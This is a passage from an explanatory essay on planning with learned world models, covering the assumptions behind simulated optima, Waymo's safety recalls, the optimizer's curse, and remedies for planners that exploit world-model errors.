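The strong correlation partly results from the experiment's design. The planner read only the six numbers that mattered and had a table of the exact value of every state, so errors in the distractions could not affect it. Of the 55 models, 48 were perfect models with artificial errors added. The other seven were trained neural networks, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, succeeded in only 4% of trials. It had learned without the distractions, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data.

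Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not learn that the agent carries the key after picking it up. The door therefore never opened in its simulations, and the planner never reached the goal. Random experiments worked on Google's server floor because small changes to fans and valves were enough to reveal their effects, but this task also required data on a rare event, picking up the key.

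### Comparing plans from the same starting point

Min and colleagues tested whether models predict the differences between plans correctly. They put a simulator in one state, ran many plans from it and returned to the same state before each one. If pⱼ is the predicted latent state at the end of plan j, zⱼ is the actual one, and p̄ and z̄ are the averages over all K plans, then

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

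The first term on the right is the error that all the plans share, like the 30 euros in the battery example. The second is the error in how the plans differ.

Ordinary training can leave the second error large. In most recordings, an arm that is moving left keeps moving left, so a network can predict the next image fairly well from the motion alone. Min and colleagues found that all the models they checked used the action as an input, but some predicted its effect in the wrong direction.

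They tested four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 plans from each. The error shared by all plans was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. The other combinations had unclear results on at least one measure. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. A shared error can affect the choice because these planners score a plan by its squared distance from the goal, so a shift that affects every plan equally can still change which one is closest.

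The corrections used the actual results of each plan, which a real system would not have in advance, but they are useful for finding out where a model fails. In a task with a jointed arm, replacing LeWorldModel's predictions with the actual results raised the rank correlation between the planner's scores and the true distance from the goal from 0.46 to 0.98. In a task with a cube, the correlation stayed near zero, so better predictions would not have helped. The problem there was how the planner measured distance to the goal.

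Min and colleagues then used 72 training runs to try to improve the models with different training objectives. Some objectives reduced the error in the predicted differences between plans, but none of the new ones they tested in full planning clearly raised the success rate compared with ordinary additional training. With the jointed arm, one objective reduced that error by 8%, while the measured success rate fell by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. So even a measure designed around decisions could not replace testing the model and the planner together.

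## What must be true of the world for the computed optimum to be the real one?

A planner picks the plan with the highest simulated score, Ĵ. Its owner wants the plan with the highest actual score, J, averaged over whatever chance may bring. If û is the plan that the program picks and u* is the best plan in reality, the program's choice costs the owner

J(u*) − J(û)

The computed optimum is the real one if five assumptions about the world hold. This presumes that the model was accurate when engineers built it, that the search finds the model's optimum, and that the objective measures what the owner wants.

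### The state holds everything relevant to what comes next

Engineers call this the *Markov property*, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. It means that for anyone who knows the present state and decision, the past adds nothing to the prediction:

P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t)) = P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t), x(t−1), u(t−1), …, x(0), u(0))

Suppose the battery gets so hot when it charges that it can't charge again in the next hour. A battery that has just taken in 1 MWh and one that has held 1 MWh overnight are in the same state in the model, but only the second can charge. The controller buys at 30 euros, planning to buy again at 20. The second purchase fails, so at best it sells its 1 MWh at 80 and earns 50 euros. Waiting in the first hour and buying at 20 would have earned 60.

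Adding either the battery's temperature or the previous decision to the state would solve the problem. In principle, engineers can always restore the Markov property by putting the whole history into the state, but the state then grows with every step. They usually keep only the recent past, as in the model of Google's server floor.

Records often reveal this kind of failure. If earlier readings help to predict the model's errors, the state is missing something.

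### Everything that can matter has a variable

Such a check finds only missing quantities that varied while engineers were collecting data. A grid connection that has never failed leaves no trace in the records. If z stands for everything that the model leaves out and F for the true dynamics, the assumption is

F(x, u, w, z) = f(x, u, w) for every z that can occur during the plan

Suppose the connection fails in the fourth hour. The two-cycle plan, which buys at 30 and 20 and sells at 50 and 80, leaves 1 MWh unsold and makes no profit. The early sale, which buys at 20 and sells at 50, still makes 30 euros.

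The statistician Leonard Savage thought about this problem when he worked out the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he defined a state of the world as a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten:

| Decision | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
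|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The cook can calculate the best decision from probabilities for the two columns and a value for each outcome, but the table has no column for a stove that doesn't work.

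Savage did not think anyone could apply the method to everything at once. To follow the proverb "look before you leap" literally, people would have to list every possible state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of their lives. He considered planning this way far beyond human ability, even for a picnic or a game of chess. A picnic can go wrong in ways nobody would think to list, and chess has too many positions even though its rules are fixed.

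He therefore applied the theory to *small worlds*, which are simplified versions of a larger problem. Each state in a small world stands for many more detailed states, and each outcome is itself a gamble. In the battery's small world, the state "a price of 80" covers both evenings when the connection works and evenings when it fails, yet selling seems to guarantee 80 euros.

A small world leads to the right choices if its probabilities and values agree with those of the larger world. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms even when they don't agree. Suppose the connection tends to fail on evenings with high prices. High prices then bring in less money than they appear to, and an owner who knows this will trade like someone who thinks high prices are rare. An observer can't tell from the owner's choices alone which of the two explains them. Savage thought such a mismatch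 was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but admitted he had no usable test for it.

In computer science, treating a list as complete is called the *closed-world assumption*. Raymond Reiter formalised it in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978) as a rule that treats a statement as false if the database does not imply that it is true. An airline can safely apply this rule to its own timetable. If the timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Lima, the airline doesn't fly that route. A single new entry can reverse this conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic new information never overturns a proof.

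A planner makes the same assumption about events. An event missing from both the dynamic model and the forecast of disturbances never occurs in its rollouts, however many it runs. A robot whose map lacks a wall may plan a path through it. Programmers can instead treat missing facts as unknown, but a rollout needs a definite next state, or a set of possible ones, to continue.

Some events have a variable in the model but no reliable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for cases where people can calculate probabilities or estimate them from many similar cases, and *uncertainty* for situations too unusual to group with others. A champagne maker faces a risk, because a fairly constant share of the bottles bursts every year and the loss can be treated as an ordinary cost. The battery's evening price is a risk on normal days, but it is uncertain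 in Knight's sense on the first evening after a government redesigns the electricity market.

Savage's theory is one reply to Knight. Anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they had a probability for every event, however unusual, so the battery's owner could enter a best guess. But the owner has to think of the event first, and the controller also needs a figure for what each plan would earn if the event happened. Distributionally robust planning, which allows for many possible probability distributions, has the same limitation because it covers only outcomes the model can describe.

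### The dynamics stay as they were when the model was built

If fₜ is the true rule for the next state at time t, and Pₜ is the true distribution of the disturbances, this assumption is

fₜ = f and Pₜ(w) = P(w) at every step of the plan

where f and P are the rule and the distribution in the model. Batteries age, pumps clog and markets change, sometimes because people react to the system's own decisions.

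Suppose a new power line brings in cheap electricity and lowers the evening price from 80 to 25 euros. A controller that learned from older prices still predicts 80. It buys at 30 and 20, sells at 50 and 25, and earns 25 euros, while the early sale would have earned 30.

The controller's errors will eventually reveal the change. If actual prices typically differ from the forecast by σ euros, a lasting shift of δ euros stands out clearly from chance after about

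(2σ/δ)² days

With a σ of 70, a drop of 55 euros takes about a week to notice, and a drop of 10 euros takes more than six months. Smaller changes take longer to notice, although they also do less damage each day.

### The available decisions include a good one

A planner chooses from the set U of plans that its designers gave it. The owner may have other options, which make up a larger set U⁺. The assumption is

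max of J(u) over U = max of J(u) over U⁺

Suppose the grid operator would pay 100 euros a day for keeping the battery ready for emergencies. A controller that can only buy, sell or wait earns 80 euros a day, because accepting the offer isn't one of its options.

The planner also produces an optimum when all its options are bad. If a fault makes the battery overheat, the right decision may be to disconnect it. A controller without that option picks whichever of buying, selling and waiting has the best score. An engineer could set an alarm for unusually low scores, but if the model has no variable for temperature, the score will look normal.

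### The measurements mean what the model takes them to mean

State estimation relies on the sensor equation y = h(x) + v. The function h has to describe how the sensors actually respond, and the noise v has to average zero.

A Kalman filter reduces random noise, but it can't remove a constant error that it has no variable for. If the battery's meter always reads 0.2 MWh too high, the estimated charge settles 0.2 MWh above the true value. The filter's uncertainty estimate stays small because the filter calculates it from the assumed noise, not from the true charge. The controller may then schedule the sale of electricity that the battery doesn't have.

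A sensor can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A thermometer next to a cold-air vent correctly measures the air there while the servers across the room overheat. Self-driving cars have a harder version of this problem, because their software has to turn camera and laser readings into categories such as "closed lane".

### Why nobody can prove that a model is true

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. They were writing about the earth sciences, where officials use groundwater models, for example, to decide where to store nuclear waste.

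They argue that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as formal logic, where people stipulate everything relevant. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs data on rock that nobody has drilled, so engineers estimate it from a few small samples. Measuring those samples also requires assumptions.

A correct prediction does not prove that the model is correct, because a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out. For example, if a battery model predicts prices 5 euros too low and also ignores a 5-euro fee on each sale, its forecast of the income from each sale will be correct until the fee changes.

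A wrong prediction is ambiguous too. In one of their examples, someone says they will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but they go out because their mother has died. The statement was an honest but incomplete account of what they intended. Similarly, when a model fails, its developers may not know whether they got a rule wrong or left something out.

Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that a model deserves more confidence as it passes a wider variety of tests against data, but that no number of tests can make it certain. They thought models were most useful for exploring what would happen under different assumptions and for showing where more data would help.

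One objection is that no scientific theory meets their standard for verification. Engineers who call a model valid usually mean that it is accurate enough for a particular purpose, which is a claim they can test.

### When ranking the decisions correctly is enough

A planner's model only has to put the best plan first, as the earlier battery example with a shared error of 30 euros showed. If e(a) = Ĵ(a) − J(a) is the error in the score of plan a, the plan with the best simulated score is also the best in reality exactly when

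e(a) − e(b) ≤ Ĵ(a) − Ĵ(b) for every other plan b

The errors in the two plans' simulated scores must differ by no more than the scores themselves do. Anything that affects all plans equally, such as a fixed monthly connection fee, doesn't affect the comparison.

The controller can even ignore grid failures. If the connection fails in the fourth hour with probability q, the two-cycle plan earns 80 − 80q euros on average, and the early sale earns 30. The two-cycle plan remains the best until q exceeds 62.5%, so leaving out this risk doesn't change the choice of plan on any ordinary grid.

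An omitted factor is more dangerous when it affects the chosen plan more than the others, as battery wear did with the two-cycle plan.

Correct ranking is also not enough when a plan must respect a limit. If a model predicts every temperature in a server room 2°C too low, it may rank the plans perfectly by energy use, but the program will accept some that overheat the servers.

Oreskes and her colleagues' argument also applies to rankings, because a model that ranks plans correctly in mild weather may not do so in a heatwave. But a ranking is easier to test than a whole model. An operator can try two plans under similar conditions and compare the results, without knowing whether every equation is right. This works best when the system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and mistakes do little harm, and is much less useful for rare, dangerous situations on the road.

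### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its safety recalls show how these assumptions fail in practice. It reports the recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and usually fixes the problem by updating the software in cars it owns. In six reports from 2024 to 2026, Waymo left the cause field blank or marked it "NR" (not reported), although some of these reports explain the problem elsewhere.

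Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* only outlines how the cars choose what to do. A neural network predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate layer of software checks them. Waymo runs simulations on a huge scale to train and test the software, but it does not say that a car on the road simulates several plans and carries out the one with the best score. The recalls are therefore not evidence about that method in particular. Still, any car that chooses its path from predictions depends on the same assumptions.

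The last column of this table is an interpretation of Waymo's descriptions and of press reports:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Missing variable or wrong dynamics |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Misleading measurement and incomplete map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Measurement or response |
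| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Wrong estimate of others' intentions |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove on towards flood water | Unclear, but not detection |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Changed road, missed signs, wrong priorities |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Changed road, poor recognition or response |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Possibly an incomplete state |

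Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. An order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. For the Markov property to hold, the state must therefore include the last signal as well as what the car can see at that moment. It is not clear whether Waymo's software lost track of the order or made some other mistake. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

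The towed truck may be a case of a missing variable. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix in December 2023 that was driving straight along a turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

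Waymo attributes the problem to its software, which "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the towed vehicle. The angle of a vehicle's wheels is normally a good clue to where it will go, but a towed pickup goes wherever the tow truck pulls it. A model that predicts each vehicle separately has no variable for the link between them. If Waymo's model did include the link, its rule for how such a pair moves was wrong. Either way, the first collision did not prevent the second, because both cars ran software with the same defect.

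Police sometimes slow a whole freeway by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, which gives crews time to clear debris. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by this manoeuvre at first but slowing down anyway. In November 2026, a Waymo car tried to overtake a patrol car that was doing this. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A planner cannot infer from a patrol car's position and speed alone that it is closing the road. Without a variable for that instruction, the planner will treat the gap beside the patrol car as a chance to pass.

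Road closures break the assumption that the road still matches the map. A lane that was open when it was mapped may since have closed, and the car must detect the closure from signs and cones or receive it in a map update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. These closures were planned, so a map could have included them.

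On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, which it does not specify, or both. A wrong priority is a fault in the scoring, and it could send a car into a construction zone even if the car had modelled the road perfectly.

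The June update addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then made another update intended to reduce how often its cars encountered closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

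California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

The utility pole is a clearer case of a misleading measurement. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions:

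- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car had detected the pole and misjudged what it was. If the software treated the edge missing from the map as nonexistent, it was making something like the closed-world assumption. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

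Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is less specific about what caused 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the barrier. None of the collisions caused injuries.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo's account fits several explanations. The software may have underestimated the depth or the water's effect on the car, it may have given too little weight to the danger, or it may not have considered stopping in the lane.

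On the same day, Waymo made an interim change to the conditions in which its cars operate, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Staying away is a good decision that doesn't require the cars to handle water any better.

The school-bus recall shows that an assumption can fail even when nothing on the road has changed. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that, as a result, cars stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights were sometimes classed as being in its way and drove on. The existing feature for avoiding priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until the predictions it relied on changed.

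The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo received 12 citations but reported no collisions. It tested a correction and installed it in every affected car by 17 November. A year later, NHTSA began to investigate whether that correction had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations in the new investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction.

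## Why does searching harder for the best option favour the model's mistakes?

Every simulated score contains some error. Even if the errors average zero across all plans, the winning plan's score tends to be too favourable, because an error in a plan's favour makes it more likely to win. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a planner selects a plan because the model overrates it.

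### The optimizer's curse

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. As before, Ĵ and J are a plan's simulated and actual scores, û is the program's choice and u* is the best plan in reality. The simulated score of û is at least as high as that of u*, while its actual score can't be higher. Therefore

Ĵ(û) − J(û) ≥ Ĵ(u*) − J(u*)

The right side is the error in the score of one fixed plan, which averages zero if the scores are unbiased. The left side is the error in the score of the chosen plan, so it must average zero or more.

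To see how large the effect can be, suppose that n plans are equally good and their scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest error is below z only if all n errors are, which has probability F(z)ⁿ, where F(z) is the probability that a single error is below z. The average of the highest error is then

∫ z × n F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ f(z) dz

where f is the bell curve. This gives:

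| Number of plans | How much better the winner looks than it is, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

If ten battery plans would each earn 60 euros, and their scores are typically off by 10 euros, the plan with the highest score will appear to earn about 75 euros.

The overestimate is smaller when the plans differ in quality. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when the plans are equally good. With a gap of three standard deviations, it is 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrected a mistake in the original simulation that had made the effect look too small.

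Errors that plans share also add less to the overestimate. Suppose two equally good plans are each scored 10 euros too high or too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overestimated by 5 euros on average. If both scores always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero. The cross-entropy method tries many similar plans, which tend to have similar errors, so 9,000 rollouts produce a smaller overestimate than 9,000 independent scores would.

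### When the curse changes the decision

If all the plans are equally good, the battery's owner is disappointed but loses nothing, since no other plan would have earned more. The curse can cost money when the model is less accurate about some plans than others.

Suppose the controller knows that a familiar plan earns exactly 70 euros. It also considers unfamiliar plans that would each earn 60, but its estimates of their earnings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. If it considers one unfamiliar plan, it wrongly prefers that plan 16% of the time. With ten, it chooses wrongly 82% of the time, and with a hundred it almost always does. Searching more plans makes the decision worse because the controller has more chances to find a large overestimate.

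Smith and Winkler's remedy was to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the owner knew beforehand. When both follow bell curves, the corrected score is

m + (Ĵ − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true value of plans of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the score. If m is 60 and both τ and σ are 10, a score of 76 becomes 68. The controller then keeps the familiar plan, whose score needs no correction because it has no error. If these assumptions are right, the corrected score of the chosen plan is correct on average, however many plans the program compares.

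Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the assumed probabilities should come from. In this example, every unfamiliar plan earns exactly 60 euros, so τ should be zero. If τ is wrongly set to 10, an unfamiliar plan still wins when it scores above 80. That happens 21% of the time with ten such plans and 90% of the time with a hundred.

One answer is to estimate τ from past results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this at Meta, which tests product changes on some users and launches the ones that look best. Their method reduces most estimates but barely changes extremely high ones, to preserve the strongest signals. This would work badly for a planner whose highest scores came from its model's worst mistakes. A planner may also have no past results for the unfamiliar plans that most need correcting.

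The winner's curse can occur without random errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can occur even with unlimited data from random experiments. In a version of the paper's example, a machine's output rises steadily to 100 at 99% of full power, then drops to zero at full power. An engineer fits a straight line through zero to the results, and would get the same line with more data. The line's typical error across all settings is less than 6, but it predicts an output of 99.5 at full power, so the program chooses full power and the machine produces nothing.

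Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to increase employment. They designed the simulation so that no method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation, which uses a predictive model to estimate how many refugees would have found work, still showed gains of around 60%. Studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75% with this kind of evaluation. The simulation shows that the evaluation could have produced those gains without any real improvement, though it doesn't show that they were false.

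Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 evaluated the decisions with the same type of model that had chosen them, and 35 of those used exactly the same model. If past decisions were made at random, researchers can instead look at the outcomes in cases where the past decision matches what the program would have chosen. This avoids the bias that comes from evaluating decisions with the model that chose them, but the results can be very noisy when there are many possible decisions.

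### Winning the simulated game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a program that learned to play a video game inside its own simulation. The program sometimes did very well there but failed in the real game, a scenario from *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of more than 750 counts as solving the game.

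They recorded random play and trained a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that keeps the highest-scoring controllers and varies them.

The model predicts a range of possible next states and draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, gives the average scores at five temperatures:

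| Temperature | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier program scored 820.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

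At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could get a nearly perfect score without using a trick or learning to dodge.

More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too hard to learn. A trick that depends on an exact response from the model often fails when the response varies. Ha and Schmidhuber could only find the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game, because the simulated scores were highest at 0.10. Even at the best temperature, results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556.

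### Longer searches, worse plans

Planners that search for a new plan each time can have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. Adversarial examples are images that a computer has adjusted until a classifier confidently labels them, say, "cat", although they look nothing like a cat. A planner similarly adjusts a plan until a world model predicts that it reaches the goal.

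Their main test used DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder is an existing image-recognition network. In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door from one room to another. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan from the same starting point to see whether it worked.

Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model's prediction of how far from the goal the plan would end kept falling. In some cases, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal when it actually ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

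To see why, Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared their predicted and actual costs. In round 10, the actual difference in cost between two plans was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%. The rest of the predicted difference was model error, so the search was by then choosing plans mostly because of the model's mistakes about them.

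They repeated the test with other tasks, with the MPPI planner, and with two more world models: LeWorldModel and JEPA-WM, which comes from the study by Terver and colleagues. The fourth column shows how many problems the planner solved after at least one round, and the fifth shows how many of those its final plan failed. The last two columns show the final plan's success rate without and with the remedy described below:

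| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some point | Then lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 (52%) | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 (47%) | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 (17%) | 62% | 72% |
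| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 (16%) | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 (14%) | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 (8%) | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 (7%) | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 (7%) | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 (6%) | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 92% | 88% |
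| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 100% | 92% |

In seven of the thirteen combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost none. A long search therefore doesn't always lead to serious exploitation of the model's mistakes, and results can differ between tasks even with the same world model. DINO-WM lost half its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT, where the agent pushes a block, or in a maze.

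These tests carried out each plan without replanning. The published settings for Wall stop each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and allow replanning. With a second plan, the planner's success rate was 88%.

### Why the model couldn't detect the bad plans

The model's predicted cost was a poor basis for rejecting bad plans in tests by Tian and colleagues, who tried several measures on problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round. Given one plan that still worked and one that had stopped working, the predicted cost identified the failing plan 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

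Measuring how far the predicted final state was from the training data did no better, at 47% and 46%. The best of several other tests for unfamiliar states reached 56% and 63%. These tests fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted futures look successful. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image.

The planned actions gave slightly more information about which plans would fail. On Wall, some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data, and the share of such actions in a plan identified the failing one 63% of the time. Limiting actions to the range in the data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom, another task with a door. Even actions within that range can form a sequence that the model predicts badly.

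### The round-trip check

The researchers' remedy checks whether a plan's actions match the changes the model predicts. They trained a small second network on recorded data to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During a search, this network is applied to the states that the world model predicts. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the mismatch counts against the plan.

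Each step of these world models covers five actions, and many different sequences lead to the same place. For example, moving left and then right can have the same result as moving right and then left. The second network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it predicted the sum almost perfectly, but a version that estimated each action separately did no better than always guessing the average.

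The planner then minimises

ĉ + β × (σ_c / σ_r) × r

where ĉ is the predicted cost and r is the average squared mismatch. The spreads of these two quantities across the current candidates, σ_c and σ_r, put them on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch counts. The check doesn't have to identify every failing plan. It only has to add enough to the cost of failing plans to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for them.

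The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and cut the share of solved problems that the planner later lost from 52% to 10%. It added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time and did not require retraining the world model. With replanning, the check raised success only from 88% to 89% on Wall, but from 70% to 81% on Cube.

The check did not significantly improve the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and five of them had lower measured success with it. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to such planners. Engineers can find out which planners need it by running each one on about 50 problems and carrying out its plan after every round, but this requires a simulator or a safe place to test.

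### The mistake in the Wall data

The large effect on Wall came partly from a mistake in DINO-WM's training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The usual test of prediction error did not reveal the problem.

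When the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose to 82%, or 85% with positions read from the images. Further training with the original positions reached only 42% on a smaller set of problems. The 39% result is therefore a poor guide to how badly a planner would do with correct data, but it shows that a planner can find a mistake that ordinary testing missed, and that the round-trip check can prevent most of the damage even if nobody knows about the mistake.

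### Other remedies and their costs

Stopping the search early takes little computation, but someone has to work out when to stop. Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round using separate problems, and the planner then succeeded on 56% of Wall problems and 68% of Cube problems, compared with 76% and 79% with the check. Tripling the number of candidate plans in each round did not significantly help the ordinary planner.

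Another remedy is to train several models and penalise plans on which they disagree, as Google's cooling program did. Using five networks in this way raised success on Wall to 61%. The method requires training the extra networks and running them during the search, and it can't detect an error that all the networks have learned. Such an error is likely when they learn from the same mistaken data.

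A planner can also penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar states. As with the Bayesian correction, a plan with a less reliable score then needs a higher score to be chosen. However, the penalty can rule out good plans that nobody has tried. It also depends on recognising unfamiliar states, and the predictions for the failing plans on Wall and Cube mostly looked familiar.

Retraining aims to correct the model itself. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, let a gradient planner make plans with DINO-WM, carried them out in a simulator and trained the model on what actually happened. They also tried adversarial training, which makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. These are the success rates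 with replanning in a revised version of the paper:

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that more data wasn't enough because small changes to a plan could still change its predicted score erratically, which misled the gradient planner. Adversarial training made the predicted score change more smoothly. With only 50 trials per result, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

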